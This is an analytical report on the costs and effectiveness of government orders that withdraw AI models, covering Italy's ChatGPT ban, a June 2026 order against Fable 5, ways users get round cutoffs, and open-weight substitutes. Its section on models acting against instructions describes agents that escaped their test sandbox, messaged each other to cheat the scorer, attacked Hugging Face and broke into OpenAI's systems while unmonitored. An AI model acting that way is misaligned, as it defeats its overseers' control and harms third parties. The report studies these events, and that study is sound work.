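Italy's ban came as a surprise and applied to only one country, so economists could compare Italians with similar people nearby. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used GitHub's public activity logs to compare the change in Italian users' work after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries alike. They reported that Italian output had fallen by about half. A year later they replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found almost the opposite.

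| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,374 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release, a packaged version of a program, that day | Whether a user produced anything that day, such as a code change or a release |
| First two working days | Down about 50% among users who listed an employer or other organisation | Up about 10% among users with newer accounts, no clear change among the rest |
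| Other period measured | Next three working days: no clear effect | First four working days together: up about 8% among users with newer accounts, while the rest closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests) |

The evidence for the 50% fall was always weak. On an average day only 2.4% of the users with an organisation published a release, so a fall of half means roughly a dozen fewer Italians did so. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and users who listed no organisation showed none either. In the larger sample, the share of all users publishing a release fell by less than 0.2 percentage points over the same two days, which could easily be chance. This is only weak support for the earlier result, though Kreitmeir and Raschky say it confirms it.

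They explain the rise among newer users by suggesting that ChatGPT had been hindering them. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners may have spent hours on code that never worked. Experienced users seem to have lost a useful tool, since the share of them closing an issue on a given day fell by about 0.4 percentage points from a base of 2%. This would make sense if they had mainly used ChatGPT for debugging.

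The study has limits. It treats anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, and it records whether people produced anything but not how valuable the work was. It also covers only four working days after the ban, because Easter followed. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, objects that software goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, which such a short period can miss.

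Both versions found that Italians looked for ways round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on the first working day, on a 100-point index, and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from, hardly changed overall, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%.

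These figures show that people tried to get around the ban, but not how many succeeded, because Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, but some of the Italians in the study were probably using ChatGPT throughout the ban. The estimates may therefore understate the effect, good or bad, of losing access completely.

### Italian share prices

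*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matches 228 listed Italian firms with 228 in other European countries by industry, size and profitability. It treats information and professional services as the industries most exposed to ChatGPT. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, the exposed Italian firms' shares did about 9% worse than expected from the comparison. Small and young firms did about 7% worse than large and old ones, perhaps because ChatGPT had been helping them catch up with bigger rivals.

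The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. The 9% is therefore a difference between kinds of firm and does not measure Italy's total loss.

The fall in value is also far too large to be the cost of four weeks without a chatbot. A company valued at 15 times its yearly profit that earned nothing for four weeks would lose about a thirteenth of one year's profit, or roughly 0.5% of its value. Investors must mostly have been reacting to something longer-lasting, such as the chance of stricter AI rules in Italy. The share prices of exposed firms did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits this explanation. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about regulation may have done lasting damage to confidence.

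Their evidence on financial analysts comes closer to measuring lost access. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company, so news about the company should have affected both groups. The group in Italy became about 11% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. Italy's public holiday on 25 April, which most other countries do not share, could explain some of that drop. But in a later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the same researchers used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban, which makes the link to ChatGPT more believable.

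### Programmers without Fable 5

The June 2026 outage was a test of what happens when people lose only the best model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua looked at their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and whether someone merged them, or accepted them into the project, within a week.

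When Fable 5 was available, the developers used it for 82% of the pull requests that named a Claude model. During the outage, that share fell below 1%, and three quarters of the requests named Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests merged was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval: 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher). Each developer opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the outage, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

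Merging is an easy test to pass, since about 93% of these developers' pull requests were already getting merged before the launch. That left little room for a better model to help. In a sample that Hua examined, the author had personally merged 95% of the pull requests, so a merge mostly means that the author was satisfied. It does not show how long the work took or whether developers put off hard tasks until Fable 5 returned. The main estimate also depends on the only about 7% of pull requests during the outage that carried a line crediting Claude. Even so, the study is good evidence that most of these developers found an adequate substitute almost at once.

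### Would an outage cost more now than in 2023?

People depend on AI more than they did. In an experiment with tools from the first half of 2025, AI made experienced programmers about 20% slower. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft engineers, found that agents raised the number of merged pull requests and that the gain had not faded almost four months after the rollout.

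Measuring lost activity would overstate lost output, though. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 developers, found that successive AI tools raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180% but releases by only about 30%. If losing every tool undid those gains, code changes would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. The loss could be larger at first, because teams have reorganised their work around AI and may have forgotten how to do some of it by hand.

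When an order withdraws one model, that model's users lose only the difference between it and the next best one they can get. In June that difference was small for most programmers. The substitutes would be much worse if an order covered every model above some level of ability, or if the withdrawn model had no close rival in its field. Security specialists said roughly the latter about Mythos 5.

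### What businesses and foreign staff lost in June 2026

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses which had built the models into their work "stopped mid-task", and that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy. It doesn't give the number of businesses affected or estimate their losses. Legion LegalTech described its losses as existential when it sued, but no court tested that claim. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have rebuilt much around it.

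How badly a company suffered probably depended on its preparations. *Frontier model offline by official order* (Chizhik, 2026) told cloud engineers in German-speaking countries that their system's design would decide whether such an order caused an outage or a smooth switch. The law firm Steptoe advised against letting critical work depend on a single model. The advice is sensible, but keeping a second model ready costs money because a company has to test both whenever it changes anything.

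The order shut out Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks or more. They were formally targets, but nobody is known to have accused any of them of wrongdoing.

Greenberg Traurig told other employers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of people using AI. An employer with such controls could end up giving a French engineer worse tools than the American at the next desk. Anthropic's customers didn't have to make that choice because the company cut everyone off, but they might have to if a later order left American users connected.

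### The defenders' letter

Nearly 150 people had signed the open letter from security specialists by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Its organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported that the signatories thought the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

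Their reasoning is plausible. The order took the best tool for finding software flaws away from law-abiding defenders, while attackers could keep using other models, and some may have had stolen or borrowed access anyway. After a defender finds a flaw, someone still has to write and install the repair, so losing a few weeks of searching can leave the flaw open for longer.

However, nobody is known to have traced a successful attack to the loss of the models, and doing so would be hard. Defenders also kept some good alternatives. Anthropic said that access to all its other models would continue, which presumably included the earlier Mythos model that selected organisations had been using since April. The cutoff probably did defenders modest harm, which would have grown if the outage had lasted until attackers had tools as good as Mythos 5.

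### Allies and customers look elsewhere

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report the warning, compare the situation with GPS, which the United States controlled and could deny to others in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems, even though Europe was an ally.

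Few countries could do the same with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind them. A middle-sized country can more realistically run an open-weight model on its own machines, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says European and Asian customers are already looking for "less erratic" suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries that leave American AI will turn mostly to China.

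Neither gives figures for customers who left because of the order. Hua offers a little evidence about users' habits. In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, only 27% of the developers' pull requests named it, compared with 82% before the outage. The true share was perhaps nearer 37%, because one prolific developer's requests no longer named any model. Some users had evidently settled on another model, but it was often Opus 4.8, so Anthropic kept them as customers. A ministry choosing a supplier for ten years may react more strongly than a programmer choosing a model for a few hours' work.

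A country that switched to a model like Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, for defence would have been safe from an American order but, at least in the summer of 2026, less well protected from hackers. That July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 successes, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

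### Caution among developers

A company that has seen a rival lose its best product three days after launch may delay its own launches or release a weaker version. Safety orders are partly meant to encourage this caution, but it does harm when a developer holds back something useful because it cannot tell what will provoke an order. Axios reported fears that American companies would stop building tools for finding and fixing flaws. The Council on Foreign Relations raised a broader worry that slow government review could hurt investment in AI, because investors are counting on rapid adoption.

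An order can also discourage people from reporting problems. Within two days of Amazon's warning to officials, both models were offline for everyone, including Amazon's own cloud customers. A researcher who finds the next jailbreak may tell only the developer, or nobody. The developer and the government would then know less about the dangers they are supposed to manage. It is too early to say whether this has happened.

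### Hospitals, banks and networks

An order could do the most harm by cutting off a model that an essential service depends on. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, banks already use machine learning widely to detect fraud and are starting to let AI agents make some decisions. Security teams at large companies use frontier models. Some firms that monitor networks for intruders say AI has cut the time to investigate an incident from hours to minutes. If they lost their model during an attack, investigations would take hours again.

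Ordinary backup plans may not help with a legal ban, because the supplier cannot undo it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies plan for a supplier's technical failure, which the supplier can repair. Many customers would also switch to the same substitute within an hour, and its provider might not have enough machines to serve them all. If twenty hospitals had chosen the same model to sort urgent cases, all twenty would need extra staff on the same evening.

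No hospital or bank is known to have suffered serious harm in June. The timing of the order explains much of that, since an essential service would rarely hand important work to a model in its first three days. The same order a year after launch could have done much more harm. A government that has doubts about a model therefore has good reason to act before people depend on it, even though the evidence of danger is usually weakest then.

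A government could let essential services keep a model for a few weeks while everyone else loses it. This works if the danger comes from members of the public misusing the model, but not if the model itself is the danger, for example because it has started sabotaging the systems it works on. Hospitals and banks would then be the first places to remove it from. They would need the kind of fallbacks that O'Brien and colleagues recommended, and would have to practise using them beforehand.

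### Are these costs small beside a catastrophe?

Defenders of emergency orders can argue, often rightly, that lost work and annoyed allies matter little if the alternative is an engineered pandemic or an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals. If a pandemic would kill millions of people, an order that made it even slightly less likely would be worth several weeks of disruption.

The harm to bystanders has to be weighed against only the part of the danger that the order removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown costs bystanders $2 billion and officials see a 5% chance of a cyberattack that would do $200 billion of damage. An order that removed the whole danger would prevent $10 billion of expected damage, more than the shutdown costs. But if the attackers could do the same thing with another model nine times out of ten, the order lowers the chance of an attack by only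 half a percentage point. It then prevents $1 billion of expected damage, half of what the shutdown costs. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic's tests suggest, the June order may have been a case of this kind.

Some harm to bystanders also makes the catastrophe that the order is meant to prevent more likely. A hospital that loses a security tool is easier to attack, so its loss both adds to the order's harm and reduces its benefit. False alarms add more harm. If officials issue ten orders for every real emergency, the benefit of the one that prevents a disaster has to outweigh the harm from all ten, and by the tenth a developer may be slower to believe them.

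The harm also depends on how long the cutoff lasts. A day without a model harms most users very little, but after two weeks the losses have added up and some customers may have left for good. An order that was reasonable at first can be hard to defend weeks later if nobody has found new evidence of danger.

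## How do people get round a cutoff, and how much does that weaken it?

A cutoff usually stops casual users, but people with skill, money or a strong motive can often get round it. They can keep using the banned service by hiding who or where they are, run a copy of it themselves, or switch to a substitute.

Under the June 2026 order, the only easy way round the cutoff was to switch to another model. Anthropic blocked all requests for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so faking a location didn't help, and no customer had ever had the weights. If Anthropic had blocked only foreign users, some of them would have got round the cutoff by posing as Americans. The total shutdown was the hardest version to evade, but it affected far more bystanders.

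### Access from countries where a model is not offered

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. At first, people needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. China also restricts access itself. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) measured how well these restrictions kept scientists out.

Researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained software to tell the two versions apart, partly by words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". They then ran the software on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before journal publication. By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer it.

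The software was probably not just misclassifying foreign scientists' English as ChatGPT's. It wrongly flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts from preprints that predated ChatGPT's launch, and the rate was not consistently higher for the restricted countries. Legal Chinese chatbots don't explain the gap either, because it appeared before the first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public at the end of August 2023.

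The restrictions may still have reduced use. Scientists who are not native English speakers have more reason to want their writing polished, so without restrictions even more of them might have used ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use where OpenAI did not offer the service. But more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the study is mostly about Chinese scientists, who are skilled and have a strong reason to get round the restrictions. It provides little evidence about casual users, though Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy which suggests that bans discourage them more than professional users.

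Some of the persistent users were probably businesses or developers. In July 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI tightened its blocking because it kept detecting API traffic from China. People who only want to try a chatbot rarely use the API. In Italy, the evidence on ordinary people is a jump in searches for VPNs during the 2023 ban. This shows that people were interested in getting round the block, but not that they succeeded.

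A well-funded company with enough hidden access to a model could use its answers to train a model of its own, which is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with an Anthropic model. The Decoder said the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattack tests fitted the accusation, but that is far from proof. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot got a great many answers from Anthropic's model even though Anthropic does not sell to China.

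Lists of approved users are harder to get past than country blocks, but they can also fail. The White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos while only selected organisations were supposed to have access.

### Tornado Cash

The American action against Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, is the closest thing to an attempt to withdraw software that nobody controls. Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a network whose payments anyone can inspect. Users put a fixed amount into a shared pool and later take the same amount out to a new address, so an observer cannot easily link the deposit to the new address. A pool hides each user better when more people use it.

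Tornado Cash consists of programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. Its developers made them unchangeable in 2020, so not even they could switch them off. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it anyway, saying that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tracks what happened until the end of 2023.

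Average weekly transactions fell by 72%, with deposits dropping from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Tornado Cash's programs still worked, but its main websites had gone offline, so people who depended on a web page could no longer reach the programs easily. Some cryptocurrency exchanges also blocked payments connected to Tornado Cash. Tokens that give holders a vote on how it operates lost about 60% of their value within days and did not recover, so investors evidently expected lasting damage.

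Users withdrew large sums from Tornado Cash just after the sanctions were announced, then gradually refilled its pools. All but the largest pool ended up holding more than before the sanctions, but the numbers of transactions and new addresses stayed low. Tornado Cash therefore remained usable, though it hid people less well because fewer people were using it.

The 72% fall doesn't measure the change in money laundering, because Ethereum's records don't show who users are or what they want. The sanctions did not bind most foreigners. Law-abiding Americans who wanted privacy had the most reason to stop, and criminals had the least. The best sign that the sanctions affected serious launderers is that the largest pool, which held most of the money, did not fully recover, though honest rich people may have left it too.

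The Treasury also had some influence over the companies that keep Ethereum running. Firms called builders choose which payments go into each new block of the network's records, and twelve of them built about 79% of the blocks. For the first year, the share of blocks that included Tornado Cash payments generally rose. After a court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, in litigation that was still going on a year later, some large builders began to leave these payments out. Two builders built more than half of the blocks that still included them.

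Those blocks earned lower fees on average, so Brownworth and colleagues think the builders who kept going acted on principle. They see the dependence on so few firms as a weakness in Ethereum's resistance to censorship. But a user needs only one willing builder, and earlier research they cite found that refusals by the others delayed a Tornado Cash payment by seconds.

### Copies of open-weight models

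An open-weight model resembles Tornado Cash in that its developer cannot take it back. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently ends a developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards. A government could still pressure download sites and cloud companies, much as the Treasury's sanctions led websites and exchanges to drop Tornado Cash. Casual use would probably fall a lot, but dedicated users would keep their copies.

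A model would be harder to suppress than Tornado Cash for two reasons. Tornado Cash gets worse for everyone when people leave, but a model works equally well however few people use it. Tornado Cash payments are also public, so officials could count them and ask block builders to refuse them, whereas running a model on a private machine leaves no such record.

The largest models are easier to suppress because they need so much hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, about 22 times what a 64-gigabyte laptop has. Moonshot, its developer, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open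 AI strategy is changing the race*).

But people can pay a company that already runs the model instead of buying the machines. AISI tested models on a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At advertised prices, a run cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for two hosted Claude models. A government could order cloud companies on its own territory to drop an open-weight model. Hosts in other countries could still offer it, and users who lost their local host would then look for access abroad, as Chinese users of ChatGPT did.

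The need for expensive machines may not last long either. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best AI available a year or less earlier. If that still holds, a model roughly as good as Fable 5 was at its launch could run on a home computer by the middle of 2027, without a cloud company.

### How good are the substitutes?

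Ordinary users cannot copy a model like Fable 5, because its weights are secret. They can switch to another hosted model, unless the government restricts that one too, or to an open-weight model, which no government can withdraw. The value of a long cutoff therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind the withdrawn model.

One way to measure how far open-weight models trail hosted ones is to take an open-weight model's test score and find the first day a public hosted model scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for general ability, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, made its own estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

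| Source | Period | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | The best available at the time | 4 on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattack | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
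| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |

The estimates use different tests, so they do not show a trend. They also leave out companies' unreleased hosted models. The three-month figure may be too low, since *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (VnExpress, 2026) reported in November that new tests by Artificial Analysis suggested Chinese open-weight models were weaker than estimated. A reasonable summary for late 2026 is a lag of three to six months in general ability and about six months in cyberattack.

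Less than five months after Fable 5 launched, anyone with enough hardware could download and run a model that was better overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337 on the index that Raschka used. The first hosted model to reach that score was Fable 5.1, so the original Fable 5 must have scored lower. Even if the government had never lifted the June order, it would have kept that general level of ability from determined foreigners for at most 145 days.

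The order was about hacking, where the gap is wider. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of browser attack in the summer tests, which also included a simulated company network with 32 steps from first entry to full control. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

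But averages can understate the danger. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best hosted models succeeded in six and seven. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker, at least against a target like the simulated one, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. By October an open-weight model could also attack real software. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

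Whether a substitute can do the particular job matters more than how far it trails the withdrawn model on average. For the exploit in Amazon's report, for example, Anthropic got the same result from the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

### Where Fable 5's users went

Most of Fable 5's users probably moved to another American model, and many stayed with Anthropic. The programmers in Hua's study mostly switched to Opus 4.8, though the study could not detect people who had stopped using Claude.

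*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, looks for people getting round the cutoff in traffic through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models. Anthropic's share of that traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% two weeks later. OpenAI's share rose from 2.9% to 4.5%. The order had left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best model on the market, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*. The open-weight GLM models, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from a reported zero to 6.7%, and the post concludes that they took most of the share Anthropic lost.

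The post's own daily figures cast doubt on that conclusion. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the order, GLM traffic was 50 billion tokens, below its usual level of about 63 billion. It jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. A cheap, capable new model would probably have gained customers that week anyway. The figures also show that GLM's earlier share was closer to 2% than to zero.

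Anthropic's loss also looks smaller when measured from the week before Fable 5 came out, when its share was 19.1%. By the end of June its share had fallen by 1.5 percentage points, but total traffic had grown, so Anthropic's own traffic was up by roughly a fifth. OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most, and OpenAI's tiny share there shows how unusual they are.

Anthropic's revenue is consistent with a brief disruption. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. By late August, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of what 70,000 American companies spent on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors told Hammond that the share was low mainly because the model was expensive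 and older models could do most of the work.

Easy substitution limits the harm an order does to bystanders, but it also makes the order less effective. If a programmer can find an adequate replacement in an afternoon, so can an attacker whose plan does not need the best model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, so people who switched to it for hacking in June did lose some capability.

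### Who is stopped

There is fairly good evidence that casual users give up after a cutoff. Tornado Cash lost nearly three quarters of its activity for well over a year, although the software still worked. There is also good evidence that determined Chinese scientists get round cutoffs, but the evidence for spies and criminals, who have good reason to leave no data, is circumstantial. Nobody is known to have measured how many dangerous users a cutoff has stopped.

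Counting the users who give up can also be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to use a model for cyberattacks. Ninety are casual attackers who would each do $1 million of damage, and ten are well funded and would each do $100 million. A cutoff that stops 80 of the casual attackers and one of the well-funded ones stops 81% of the attackers but prevents only about 17% of the damage.

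The same cutoff would prevent about 61% of the damage if the model made unskilled people much more dangerous, so that each casual attacker could do $20 million of damage with its help. A leaky cutoff is therefore most useful against a model that gives ordinary people abilities they could not get elsewhere, and least useful against one that makes experts slightly faster.

How defenders use the time also matters. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Huawei needed years to replace the American software it lost, but a user who loses a hosted AI model may wait only a few months for an equally good open-weight one. During those months, a withdrawal can hold back even well-funded attackers if no other hosted model will do the job. Once an open-weight model can do it, keeping the hosted one offline mainly affects people who were willing to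 obey the order.

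## Which AI dangers can a withdrawal reduce?

A withdrawal reduces danger most when people are misusing a hosted model and have no equally capable alternative. It can also allow time to fix a newly found flaw, provided someone can fix it quickly. It does little about a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, and nothing about copies of the weights that other people already hold.

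### Misuse through a public service

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a hosted model for ten serious crimes a month, such as break-ins to company networks. That is six crimes over the 18 days of the June order. If 10% of the users responsible get around the cutoff, the order affects 5.4 of the six crimes. If 80% of the people who lose access switch to another model that works just as well, the order prevents 20% of those 5.4, or about 1.1 crimes.

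The answer changes a good deal with the quality of the substitute.

| Invented case | Users who keep access | What the others do | Crimes prevented, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal substitute | 10% | 80% switch and succeed as before | 1.1 |
| Equal substitute, no leaks | None | 80% switch and succeed as before | 1.2 |
| Weaker substitute | 10% | 80% switch and succeed half as often | 3.2 |
| No substitute | 10% | All give up | 5.4 |

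When an equal substitute exists, stopping the last 10% of users prevents only about 0.1 more crimes. A stricter order therefore gains officials very little, and it usually cuts off many more bystanders.

The row that fits depends on the task. Anthropic found that much weaker models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, so the substitutes were equal for that task. Harder tasks look more like the third row. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, its earlier Mythos model, try to turn 18 recent Firefox security fixes into attacks on browsers without those fixes, and it succeeded with eight. The company's public models could also build such attacks with their safeguards off, but fewer of them.

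A criminal would compare an open-weight substitute with the version of Fable 5 that the public could use, which had safeguards. This makes the substitute more attractive than its test scores suggest. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model released during the June cutoff, refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation that The Next Web described in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that by 25 June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

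In the table, a crime also counts as prevented if the criminal merely waits for the model to come back. The delay is useful only if someone uses it to make the crime harder to commit.

### A newly found flaw

The clearest use of the delay is to repair the model's safeguards, as Anthropic did in June. But Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks, and if each led to an 18-day withdrawal, the model would rarely be available. An order therefore makes sense only for a flaw that is dangerous and slow to fix.

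Developers can often try something milder than withdrawal first. Nvidia's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), suggests returning to an earlier version of a model or discontinuing the model if serious misuse emerges. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed how severe they are. A crude filter that blocks far too much for a week would annoy users but leave them most of the service.

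A delay could also help the people whose software the model can attack. If a model is about to make flaws in hospital systems easy to find, a delay of a few weeks might let the hospitals' suppliers find and fix them first. Figures from Anthropic's Project Glasswing allow a rough test of this idea.

By 22 May 2026, about six weeks into the programme, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw. That average presumably covers only flaws already fixed, so the true figure must be longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

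The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes suspicious and complained that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic said the number was low partly because it was early, as maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and partly because it could not see every fix. The first reason has become less convincing. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws, including less serious ones, and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, but a two- or three-week delay would evidently have made little difference to most of this backlog.

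Organisations that fix their own code are much faster. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the older Claude Opus 4.7, which the June order would have left available to them. So a short delay can work when officials know which systems they want to protect and the owners can repair them. An official made this kind of argument to Axios, saying that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. That is a better argument for delay than a general hope that everyone will patch their systems.

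Fixing a flaw can also expose people who are slow to update, because an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Defenders therefore need enough time to both write and install repairs. The delay created by a withdrawal helps them more if they have access to the model, as the government allowed for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

The argument for a brief pause is weaker outside computing. Just Security notes that the ability to find software flaws helps people fix them almost as readily as it helps them attack, and that other dangers may need a different response. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, a two-week pause is too short to develop a vaccine.

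### A model acting against instructions inside its developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI had given the agents hard hacking problems, some of them impossible, and meant to isolate every agent from the others and from the internet. Some agents found a way to leave each other messages, which they used to look for ways to cheat the automatic scorer.

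METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying more to learn how the scorer worked than to get the answers. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead. A few refused to take part.

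The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers, played a smaller part. Closing public access to every OpenAI model would not have stopped either one, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own research systems at OpenAI's request. An order like the one to Anthropic would not have stopped them either, because it restricted foreigners, including foreign employees, and American staff could have continued the test.

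Such an order might even have removed the safer version of the model, because OpenAI ran the test without the protections it gives customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the event.

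An order for OpenAI to stop the test and lock away the prototype's weights could have helped, but only if officials had learned of the attack in time. The main intrusion began on 11 July and was winding down by the 13th, as many of the agents reached the end of their runs. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on the 19th, and the company connected the two events the next day. Between the 13th and the 19th the agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems, so identifying them on the 16th could still have prevented several days of those break-ins.

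Monitoring inside the company was much more likely to work. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had such monitors in July but did not run them on this test.

A public withdrawal would be far more useful if a model started acting this way for customers, because it would stop all their agents at once. But the danger would continue if the developer kept running the same model internally. Zhang and colleagues add that the companies supplying the computers can suspend the hardware a runaway model needs to spread, which would help if the developer had lost control of its own systems.

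### Stolen or released weights

A developer cannot shut down the systems that others build on copies of its model weights, whether it published the weights or they leaked, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

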